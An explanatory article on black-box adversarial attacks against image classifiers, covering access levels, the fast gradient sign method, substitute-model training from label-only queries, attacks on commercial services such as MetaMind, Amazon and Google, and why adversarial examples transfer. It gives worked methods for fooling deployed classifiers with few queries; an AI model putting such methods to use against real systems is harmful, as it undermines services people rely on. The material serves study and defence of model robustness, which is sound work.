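# Black-box adversarial attacks on machine learning models, with labels alone and with probabilities

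## What a black-box attacker can see

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or emails, into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would not. In a black-box attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples without seeing the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. The attacker can usually send an input to the model under attack (the target model) and read the output, an exchange called a query. Anyone who uses a classifier over the internet has roughly this access.

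Some services return a probability for every class, while others return only the predicted label. This difference matters because many attacks make a series of small improvements, and the attacker needs some way to tell whether the last change helped.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found barely visible changes that fooled every image classifier they studied, on every image they tried. In one figure, all the altered photographs were classified as "ostrich". Attacks on simpler models are older. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. The basic idea has changed little since 2013. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial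 Perturbations* (2026) still starts from two pictures that look identical to people but that a network classifies differently.

### Probabilities, labels and small changes

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they do not compute a class directly. For an input $x$, the model $F$ computes a vector $F(x)$ with one probability per class, and the class it reports, the label, is the one with the largest entry:

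$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_j F_j(x)$$

A model that classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox might output the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which give the label "cat". The label would also be "cat" for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and for (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), so an attacker who sees only the label cannot tell how far the probability of "cat" is above the others. To cause a misclassification, the attacker has to move the input across the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the label changes from one class to another.

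Most work on images measures the size of the change from the original $x$ to the altered $x^*$ with one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single entry of the input, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two norms can rank changes differently. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing all 784 pixels of a 28×28 image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.8. Changing one pixel by 0.9 gives 0.9 on both, which is a larger change by the $\ell_\infty$ norm but a smaller one by the $\ell_2$ norm.

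The attacker usually fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and requires $\|x^* - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, with $p$ either 2 or $\infty$. Budgets do not carry over from one kind of image to another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white and stay readable under such a change. For a colour photograph they used 0.007. And neither norm really measures what people notice: Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, call the choice of the best similarity metric an open question. (The glossary in the NIST taxonomy sidesteps the problem. It counts any modified input that causes misclassification as an adversarial example, with no condition on size.)

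An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one wrong class that the attacker has chosen in advance, which is harder. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem without a budget, as a search for the smallest sufficient change:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } \text{label}(x+r) = t, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $t$ is the target class and $m$ is the number of entries in the input. Both formulations are still in use. Papers on attacks that minimize the change tend to report its size, while papers on attacks with a fixed budget report how often the attack succeeded within it, so their results are hard to compare.

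### The gradient, and what it gives an attacker

An attacker who has the parameters can do much better than trial and error. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to lower a cost (also called a loss), which measures how badly the model does on an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$. A common choice is $c(x,y) = -\ln F_y(x)$. For the photograph above, with a probability of 0.70 on "cat", the cost is 0.36. If that probability falls to 0.66, the cost rises to 0.42. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the cost.

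The gradient of the cost with respect to the input, $\nabla_x c$, has one number for each entry of the input: the rate at which the cost rises as that entry increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients for training, produces all of these numbers in a single backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues turned them into an attack of one step, the fast gradient sign method:

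$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x c(x,y))$$

Every entry of the input moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class $t$ and puts a minus sign in front of $\varepsilon$ to lower the loss for $t$ (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

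A model that classifies four-pixel images as "cat" or "dog" is enough to show this. It assigns "cat" the probability $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $z = w \cdot x + b$, with weights $w = (2, -3, 1, -1)$ and bias $b = -0.3$.

- The original input is $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4)$. Then $z = 0.4$, the probability of "cat" is 0.60, and the label is "cat", which is correct.
- The gradient of the cost is $-(1 - 0.60)\,w$, or about $(-0.8, 1.2, -0.4, 0.4)$. Its signs are $(-, +, -, +)$.
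- With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the altered input is $x^* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5)$. Now $z = -0.3$, the probability of "cat" is 0.43, and the label is "dog".

No pixel changed by more than 0.1, but $z$ changed by 0.7 because all four pixel changes moved it in the same direction. The model's decision boundary is the set of inputs where $z = 0$, and a change of about 0.06 per pixel would have reached it.

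The same arithmetic explains why models with large inputs are so vulnerable to attack. For a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the step shifts $z$ by $\varepsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to be the main cause of adversarial examples, and the attack's success supports their argument. On a logistic regression model (the kind in the example) that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a more complex network that classified all ten digits, the error rate under attack was 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

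Fooling a model depends on the direction of the change, not just its size, and the gradient supplies that direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, until people could hardly read them. The model still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, some sixteen times smaller, reduced accuracy to zero.

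The black-box attacker cannot compute this direction by backpropagation, and how much of it the attacker can recover depends on what the model returns. Suppose an attacker with access to probabilities raises the first pixel of the four-pixel input by 0.01. The probability of "cat" goes from 0.599 to 0.603, so the first entry of the loss gradient must be negative. The attacker can find all four signs with five queries, one on the original input and one for each pixel, and the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs. Real images have thousands of entries or more, so this crude approach would take at least thousands of queries per image. An attacker who sees only the label would receive "cat" for all five queries and learn none of the signs.

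### Levels of access

A small change to the earlier three-class photograph might move the output from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). The table shows what attackers with different access learn from the two versions.

| Access | Original | After the change | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | nothing | nothing | no-box |
| Label only | cat | cat | hard-label, decision-based, decision-only |
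| Partial scores, here the top one | cat 0.70 | cat 0.66 | top-k, partial-information |
| All scores | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | score-based, complete confidence vector |
| Full parameters | all scores and the exact gradient | all scores and the exact gradient | white-box, open-box, gradient-based |

With all the scores, the attacker sees that the change helped, by how much, and that "dog" gained what "cat" lost. With only the label, the attacker sees no sign of progress. If each further step shifted another 0.04 from "cat" to "dog", the label would stay "cat" for five more steps and switch at the sixth, when the probabilities reach 0.42 and 0.48. A step in the wrong direction, to (0.74, 0.16, 0.10), would also have returned "cat". Small steps become informative only right beside the decision boundary, where the attacker can learn from which ones flip the label.

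Partial scores reveal more than a label alone but less than the full vector, and how useful they are depends on the attacker's goal. The top score shows that "cat" is weakening, which is all an untargeted attack needs. An attacker aiming for "fox" learns nothing about that class from the top score, because the reply leaves out the score for "fox". The full vector would show this attacker that the change left "fox" at 0.10.

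"Score" is used broadly here. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of twenty black-box attacks, includes both probabilities and logits, the raw values a network computes before converting them to probabilities. Some commercial services return confidence values that do not add up to one. An attacker can use any of these, as long as the value changes when the input changes.

An attacker who cannot query the target usually obtains or trains a substitute model, crafts an adversarial example using full knowledge of the substitute's parameters, and hopes that the example also fools the target. If it does, the example is said to transfer.

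### Different meanings of "black-box"

Papers that call their attacks black-box often make quite different assumptions about what the attacker can see. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues train a substitute model using only the target's labels. The target computes a probability vector, but the attacker sees only the index of its largest entry. Papernot and colleagues say this makes the attacker more realistic, since labels are available more often than probabilities, but also weaker, since labels "encode less information about the model's learned behavior".

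Chen and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who receives a confidence score for every class. They acknowledge that the definition varies, and propose "no-box" for an attacker who cannot query the model. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) also take black-box access to mean the probabilities of all classes, and treat anything less as an additional restriction. The three restrictions they name are a limit on the number of queries, partial information (scores for the top $k$ classes), and "label-only".

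From here on, "label-only" means that the attacker sees one label per query. Ilyas and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a reply that lists $k$ labels in order of probability without their scores. A single label is the special case $k = 1$. A longer list gives the attacker more information. If the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "fox" changed from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.66, 0.24, 0.10), the ranking would stay the same, but it would change if "fox" overtook "dog", well before "fox" became the top label.

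The term "oracle" is also ambiguous. Papernot and colleagues use it for a target that returns labels, but in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) observe that "oracle attack" often refers to methods that use scores. They object that the word does not convey what information the attacker has, and instead classify attacks by that information as gradient-based, score-based, transfer-based or decision-based. Decision-based attacks rely solely on the model's final decision, which may be an image class or, for a speech recognizer, the transcribed sentence.

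The NIST taxonomy has adopted much of this vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks at deployment time into score-based and decision-based, and discuss transfer separately. They give partial scores no category of their own. They also separate the attacker's knowledge, which ranges from white-box through gray-box to black-box, from the attacker's capabilities, which include query access. The word "black-box" tends to blur this distinction. Their definition of query access covers replies with "labels or model confidences", so the term alone doesn't specify which the attacker gets. The taxonomy is wrong to describe Papernot and colleagues as training their substitute with score-based queries, since they state explicitly that the attacker sees only labels.

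### Queries and data

Black-box attackers differ in more than the feedback they receive. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and classifies them by four assumptions about the attacker.

Black-box attackers differ first in whether they can query the target before committing to a final input. Someone writing malware to get past a victim's detector may have no access to that detector. Another attacker may have the target on their own hardware, inside an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters, and be able to query it without limit. Paying users of an online service fall between these extremes because they can query the target but face rate limits, fees and the risk of drawing attention.

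The second assumption is about the feedback the attacker gets from each query, which Suya and colleagues divide into hard labels, top-k scores and the complete confidence vector. They put the top score alone under top-k, since even one score gives the attacker more information than a label alone.

The other two concern the quality and quantity of the data that the attacker starts with. Quality, in this scheme, is how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data, in the inputs, the labels or both. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete. Quantity is whether there is enough data to train a model that is useful for the attack. An attacker who downloads a ready-made classifier may hold no data and still benefit from the data it was trained on, so Suya and colleagues classify such attacks by the quality of that hidden training data.

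These assumptions give 24 combinations, and as of 2023 the survey found no published attack for 12 of them. Some of these 12 combinations are realistic. Nobody had studied attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although Suya and colleagues consider this likely in practice. Their example is someone who attacks a medical image classifier using ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Only one attack had been designed for top-k scores, which many commercial services return.

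The most studied setting was a transfer attack without queries, using ready-made models trained on data much like the target's own. This is arguably not black-box by the NIST definitions, because Vassilev and colleagues list access to data distributed identically to the training data as a typical gray-box assumption. A high success rate in that setting is therefore partly due to the data, and an attacker without such data should expect a lower one. Papernot and colleagues assumed much less, giving the attacker only one label per query and no large dataset to start from.

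## Training a substitute model from labels alone

An attacker who receives one label per query cannot measure the target's gradient by changing pixels slightly, but can compute gradients on a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute on images that the target had labelled, then used the fast gradient sign method on it to craft adversarial examples for the target. Their revised version, published in April 2017, extended the attack to targets that are not neural networks.

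Attackers used substitute models before 2016, but they had to train them on labelled data that they had collected themselves. A good image classifier may need tens of thousands of labelled examples, and few attackers can collect that many. In this attack, the target model labels the images, and the attacker needs only about a hundred to begin with.

### The attacker's knowledge and goal

The attacker knows what the inputs are (images of digits, say) and which classes the target can return, but not the target's architecture, parameters or training data. $O$ denotes the target, $F$ the substitute and $\tilde{O}(x)$ the label that the target returns for the input $x$. The attack is untargeted, so the attacker wants the smallest change $\delta$ that produces any different label, $\tilde{O}(x+\delta) \neq \tilde{O}(x)$. Finding the exact minimum is hard even with the parameters, because the problem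 is neither linear nor convex for a neural network. In practice the attacker instead takes one step of a fixed size $\varepsilon$, computed on the substitute.

### The training loop

The attacker trains the substitute in rounds, which the paper calls substitute epochs:

1. Collect a small starting set $S_0$ of typical inputs, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the inputs. For images, a convolutional network (a neural network that scans the image with small filters) is a natural choice.
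3. Query the target for the label of every image that does not have one yet.
4. Train $F$ from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

Step 5 is the new part. Papernot and colleagues call it Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. After $\rho$ rounds, the attacker extends the set $S_\rho$ to

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda\,\text{sgn}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

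The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial F_j / \partial x_i$. For a classifier with ten classes and 784 pixels, it has ten rows of 784 numbers, and row $j$ contains the rates at which the probability of class $j$ changes with each pixel. The attacker takes the row for the class that the target assigned to $x$, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by $\lambda$ in the direction of its sign, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 in the experiments. The attacker computes all of this on their own model and uses the target only to get the label.

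Suppose the current substitute is the four-pixel cat-or-dog model from earlier, with weights $(2, -3, 1, -1)$, and the target labels the image $(0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4)$ as "cat". The substitute's Jacobian row for "cat" is about $(0.5, -0.7, 0.2, -0.2)$. Moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its entry's sign gives the new image $(0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3)$, which the substitute classifies as "cat" with probability 0.75. If the attacker subtracts the step instead, the new image is the earlier adversarial example, $(0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5)$, which the substitute classifies as "dog". The attacker then queries the target with this image. If the target returns "cat", the substitute's decision boundary is in the wrong place, and the next round of training should shift it.

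The argument for stepping in these directions is that the substitute's output changes fastest along them, so capturing the target's behaviour there takes more labelled points.

Descriptions of the attack differ on the direction of the step. With the plus sign in the formula above, each new image moves deeper into the class that the target assigned. But Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, who reran the attack in *PRADA* (2018), describe the step as identical to the fast gradient sign method, which moves the image towards the boundary. *MAZE* (2020), a later paper on copying models, also writes the step with the gradient of the loss. For the usual loss $c = -\ln F_y$, that gradient is $-\nabla F_y / F_y$, so the step in these papers has the opposite sign to the step in the formula above. A reimplementation could easily move images in the opposite direction from the original without anyone noticing.

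### Why the attacker does not query random images

Querying every possible input would reproduce the target perfectly, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible 28×28 images with 256 grey levels. Papernot and colleagues tried random queries made of Gaussian noise, and the substitutes did not learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target normally receives.

Results from Juuti and colleagues support this explanation. Their comparison included an older attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which starts from uniformly random points and then searches for more points near the substitute's decision boundary. After 102,400 queries, its substitute agreed with the target on random inputs more often than any other substitute in the comparison. On real digits, however, its agreement score was 6.3%, even though the attack used the target's probabilities. Papernot and colleagues' method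 scored 95.1% with the same number of queries. The older attack's substitute had learned how the target classifies noise, which is of little use for attacking digits.

The augmentation is not meant to make the substitute accurate. Papernot and colleagues want its decision boundary to run close to the target's, since the attacker uses the substitute only to find the direction in which a small change will alter the label. A substitute can misread many digits and still give useful directions for the rest. (The paper also tests whether the signs of the two models' gradients are correlated, and finds that they are.)

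### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the set, and the target has to label every image once. With $n$ starting images, $\rho$ rounds take

$$n \cdot 2^\rho$$

queries. From 100 images, this comes to 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. The last figure is more than the number of labelled images that the target itself learned from.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, stopped this growth with reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of random items from a list. For the first $\sigma$ rounds the attacker doubles the set as before. In each later round the attacker picks only $\kappa$ images, each with an equal chance, and makes new images from those. The number of queries falls to

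$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With $n = 100$, $\sigma = 3$, $\kappa = 400$ and $\rho = 10$, this gives $800 + 2{,}800 = 3{,}600$ queries instead of 102,400.

The attacker uses all of these queries to train the substitute and can then craft any number of adversarial examples without querying the target again. For 10,000 altered images, 800 queries amount to less than a tenth of a query per image. The pixel-by-pixel method described earlier needs probabilities and at least 785 queries for a single digit.

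### Alternating steps and different kinds of target

The same paper introduced a second refinement, which reverses the step every $\tau$ rounds:

$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda \cdot (-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau \rfloor}$$

With $\tau = 3$, the attacker adds the step in rounds 0 to 2, subtracts it in rounds 3 to 5, and so on. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow recommend setting $\tau$ to the number of rounds after which the substitute stops improving much. They do not explain why reversing the step helps, but it likely does so by producing new images on both sides of the existing ones, some deeper inside the class and some nearer the boundary. They also tried shrinking the step over time, but this did not help substantially.

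To test the refinements, they trained five kinds of target on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and attacked each one from 100 other digits. The targets were:

- a neural network
- a logistic regression
- a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest margin it can find
- a decision tree, which applies a series of threshold tests to single pixels
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image.

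The table gives the percentage of test digits on which substitute and target returned the same label.

| Substitute | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, basic method | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| with alternating step | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| with alternating step and sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
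| Logistic regression, basic method | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
| with alternating step | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| with alternating step and sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

Alternating the step raised agreement for every target except the decision tree. Adding sampling lost part of that gain in most cases but cut the number of queries from 102,400 to 3,600, which is a good trade. The paper describes the combination as still better than the basic method, which is true for most pairs of substitute and target. With the combination, however, the neural network substitute agreed less often with the support vector machine (77.22%, down from 79.68% with the basic method) and much less often with the decision tree.

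No substitute matched the decision tree well. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow suggest that this is because a decision tree is not differentiable, since its output jumps from one class to another instead of changing smoothly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour classifier is not differentiable either, and the substitute network matched it on more than 80% of digits. The substitute itself must be differentiable for its Jacobian to exist. Papernot and colleagues also adapted the augmentation to use support vector machines as substitutes, with poor results. These substitutes agreed with about 80% of another support vector machine's labels but only 12% of the target neural network's, where guessing among ten digits would give about 10%.

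### The attack on MetaMind

MetaMind was a startup whose online service trained neural networks on data that customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the 50,000 MNIST training digits, waited about 36 hours, and received access to a classifier that returned only labels. MetaMind measured its accuracy at 94.97% on digits set aside from the upload. The researchers attacked this classifier without knowing its architecture or being able to change its training procedure.

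The researchers trained two substitutes for six rounds each. One started from 150 MNIST test digits, 100 for training and 50 for validation. The other started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, to check that the attack did not depend on images from the same collection as the target's training data.

| Starting images | Substitute accuracy, first training | Substitute accuracy, after six rounds | MetaMind's error rate on altered digits |
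|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| Digits drawn on a trackpad | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The error rates are for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Both substitutes were poor digit classifiers by the standards of the time, and the trackpad one misclassified a third of ordinary test digits. Its adversarial examples still worked almost as well as the other substitute's, which is the paper's best evidence that the attacker does not need data from the same source as the target's.

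As the budget grew, MetaMind's classifier put most altered digits into two classes, 4 and 8. At a budget of 0.25, it classified 89% of altered 3s as 8s. Papernot and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the altered images have many light pixels, as an 8 does. This version of the attack would be of little use to an attacker who wanted a 3 to be classified as a 7.

### Traffic signs

The second target was a network that Papernot and colleagues trained on their own machine to recognize 43 types of German traffic sign. They started two substitutes from 1,000 images each, because the larger inputs seemed to need more data, and a third from 500. After six rounds, the altered images fooled the target 64.24% to 69.03% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and fooled the substitutes more than 98% of the time. The substitute that started from 500 images was 60.12% accurate, compared with 71.42%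 for the other two, but its adversarial examples transferred at least as well.

The budget of 0.3 allows a change of at most 15% of the pixel range, because Papernot and colleagues had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for values between 0 and 1. By the doubling formula, six rounds from 1,000 images take 64,000 queries, which is more than the 35,000 images the target had learned from.

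Juuti and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on traffic-sign classifiers may hardly need the augmentation. They trained a substitute on five real images per class, labelled by the target, with no synthetic images. Adversarial examples from it fooled the target 91% of the time, although they used larger perturbations (up to about a quarter of the pixel range) and a stronger crafting method. Because the dataset contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, they also kept photographs of any one sign from appearing in both the attacker's set and the test set, a precaution that Papernot and colleagues had not taken.

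### Amazon and Google

In their last experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API, again by uploading MNIST. Amazon's model reached 92.17% accuracy on the test digits and Google's about 92%. Amazon's service also returned confidence values, but they used only the label. Starting from 100 test digits, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression as substitutes for each service, then altered all 10,000 test digits with a budget of 0.3. The table shows how many of the altered digits each service misclassified.

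| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (three rounds) | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 (six rounds) | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000 (six rounds, alternating step and sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The 96.19% for Amazon is the highest rate that the paper reports for 800 queries, and it was that high because the substitute and Amazon's model were both logistic regressions. The researchers learned this only after the attack, from a page in Amazon's documentation that described the model as a multinomial logistic regression. With this substitute, 800 queries worked about as well as 6,400. Adversarial examples also transfer readily between logistic regressions. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five of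 them on separate sets of digits and found that more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred, without any queries. The Amazon result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on hidden neural networks, for which MetaMind is the better test.

Google never disclosed what kind of model it used. Against that model, the refined method with 2,000 queries did better than the basic method with 6,400 when the substitute was a logistic regression, and worse when it was a neural network. The paper doesn't report how much its results vary between runs. When Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack ten times on digits, the success rate of the one-step method had a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, so gaps of that size are weak evidence of a real difference. Nobody can repeat the original experiment, because Google shut down the Prediction API on April 30, 2018.

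### Does the substitute's architecture matter?

An attacker who cannot see the target's architecture has to guess one for the substitute. To measure how much a bad guess weakens the attack, Papernot and colleagues trained their own target on MNIST to 99.50% accuracy and attacked it with nine different substitutes at a budget of 0.4. The substitute in the first row of the table has the same architecture as the target.

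| Convolutional layers | Units in the later hidden layers | Substitute accuracy | Adversarial examples that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200, 200 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| 2 | 200 | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| 2 | none | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| 1 | 200, 200 | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| 1 | 1000, 200 | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| 1 | 200, 200 (sigmoid) | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| 0 | 200, 200, 200 | 71.25% | 43.48% |
| 0 | 1000, 200 | 68.99% | 47.03% |
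| 0 | 1000, 500, 200 | 70.75% | 54.45% |

They conclude that the choice of architecture has a limited effect. This seems to understate a range of 43% to 76%, although most of the drop comes from removing the convolutional layers, which an attacker who knows that the inputs are images would be unlikely to do. Among substitutes that differ from the target but have at least one convolutional layer, the range is only 61% to 66%. When they varied the perturbation budget, the rates for mismatched substitutes levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%, with little gain above a budget of 0.4. These results are hard to reconcile with the much lower rates in the table, which already use a budget of 0.4.

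In the table, more accurate substitutes tend to produce more successful adversarial examples, contrary to the paper's claim that there is no apparent correlation. Across the nine substitutes, the correlation between the last two columns is about 0.88, and the three least accurate substitutes are also the three least successful. In the traffic-sign experiment, the least accurate substitute did as well as the others, but that experiment involved only three models. On balance, a more accurate substitute is usually better, though an inaccurate one can still be useful.

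Juuti and colleagues found that architecture matters more than Papernot and colleagues thought. They trained digit classifiers with one to five layers and tried every pairing of target and substitute. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, fewer adversarial examples transferred than when the architectures matched, often less than half as many. Making the substitute more complex than the target helped it reproduce the target's labels but did not help the attack.

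### Changing a few pixels instead of all of them

Papernot and colleagues compared the fast gradient sign method with an earlier method of their own, which changes a few pixels a lot and aims at a chosen class $t$. For each pixel $i$, the attacker computes a saliency value on the substitute:

$$S(x,t)[i] = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

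The value is zero unless raising the pixel increases the probability of class $t$ and decreases the total probability of the other classes. The attacker then changes the pixels for which this value is highest.

Changing 56 of the 784 pixels by the full range fooled the target 14.70% of the time on average, and changing 224 pixels raised this to 55.53%. When the attacker changed each chosen pixel by 0.7 instead of 1, the success rate fell by about half. For the same total change to the image, the two methods transferred about equally well, but the fast gradient sign method needed much less computation. These rates include any misclassification by the target, so they don't measure how often it returned the class the attacker chose.

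### How much of the success comes from the attack

The targets would have misclassified some of the altered digits without any alteration. Papernot and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that changes the target's label, but they report the share of altered test digits that the target misclassifies, and they don't mention removing the digits it already got wrong. The effect is small. Amazon's model misclassified 7.83% of the unaltered digits. Even if all of those were still misclassified after alteration, the attack would have succeeded on about 95.9% of the remaining digits, compared with the reported 96.19%. The same calculation gives about 88% for Google and 83% for MetaMind. The tutorial code for the attack, CleverHans' *mnist_blackbox.py*, leaves the attacker's 150 starting digits out of the test but does not remove the target's existing errors.

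The size of the change is a bigger concern. On a digit, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ can turn the black background visibly grey, and it is about five times the average change per pixel that Szegedy and colleagues needed with full access to the parameters. People can still read such digits, but a change this large might confuse a classifier whatever its direction. The way to find out is to add random changes of the same size, and Papernot and colleagues report no such control. (The Gaussian noise in their paper was only a source of training queries.)

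Juuti and colleagues ran this control. They repeated the original attack on digits for ten rounds, or 102,400 queries, against targets that were about 98% accurate. They then crafted adversarial examples in several ways, with a perturbation budget of 64/255, or about 0.25.

| Change | Fooled the target, any wrong class | Fooled the target, chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 24.4% | 8.3% |
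| Eleven smaller gradient steps | 57.4% | 12.2% |
| Eleven smaller steps with momentum | 40.6% | 17.0% |

With momentum, each step also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. Random changes did far less damage than the attack, so the substitute was supplying useful directions. However, the one-step method, which produced the 84% MetaMind result, succeeded only 24.4% of the time. Juuti and colleagues attribute the difference to the original target's undisclosed architecture. The smaller budget probably contributed as well. An attacker could not count on reaching 84% against another digit classifier.

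The last column gives the success rate for a chosen class, which the original experiments did not measure. Even the best method reached only 17%.

### Where the method falls short, and later versions

Part of the problem is that the synthetic images become repetitive. If the substitute changes little between rounds, the attack keeps moving each image in the same direction, and new images start to duplicate old ones. Juuti and colleagues avoided this by moving images towards randomly chosen classes in several smaller steps. They also tuned the substitute's training settings on the starting images, whereas Papernot and colleagues had used fixed settings. With the same 102,400 queries and still only labels, their attack made a digit classifier output any wrong class 87.7% of the time, up from 56.2%, and a chosen wrong class 39.3% of the time, up from 10.6%.

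When Juuti and colleagues trained substitutes on 50 real digits per class, with no synthetic images, the untargeted attack succeeded 48% of the time with labels alone and 65% with probabilities. But the probabilities made almost no difference to how often the substitute agreed with the target's labels. This would make sense if they mostly improve the directions that the attacker gets from the substitute.

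Other researchers have since used the augmentation mainly to copy models, and the copies are poor on most images harder than digits. *MAZE* reports that these copies reached 0.13 times the target's accuracy on traffic signs and 0.18 times on photographs of house numbers. In *Isolation and Induction* (2023), the method did well on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing, but poorly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the copies were close to useless. A poor copy can still be good enough for an attack. Juuti and colleagues reran the original method on traffic signs and got a substitute with an agreement score of 16.9%, but its adversarial examples hit the chosen class 41.1% of the time.

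The method is still a common benchmark. *DeepTracer* (2025), which proposes a watermark for detecting stolen models, includes it among its test attacks. The paper describes extending the method to attackers who see only the top label, although the original attack already worked under that restriction.

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) first trains the substitute on pictures from an image generator. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of queries from 10,000 to 200,000 increased the substitute's accuracy from 84.22% to 87.8% and the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68.79% to 99.32%. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports copying CIFAR-10 models with fewer than 2,500 queries and without the target's original data. According to the paper, every earlier copying attack within that limit relied on that data.

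## Why adversarial examples transfer between models

Every attack through a substitute model depends on transfer, meaning that the target must also misclassify adversarial examples made on the substitute. An attacker can use the target's labels or probabilities to train a better substitute, but transfer doesn't require them. The attacker can instead download a model that does a similar job and never query the target.

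Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer in the paper that named adversarial examples. They took six digit classifiers, altered digits just enough to fool each one every time, and gave the altered digits to the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. One classifier already misclassified 21% of its unaltered training digits, so its error rates of 21% to 25% on altered digits are little evidence of transfer. But digits altered to fool one of the linear classifiers also fooled a network with two hidden layers 35.9% of the time, and random noise of the same size never did. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so they are not just a side effect of memorizing particular training images.

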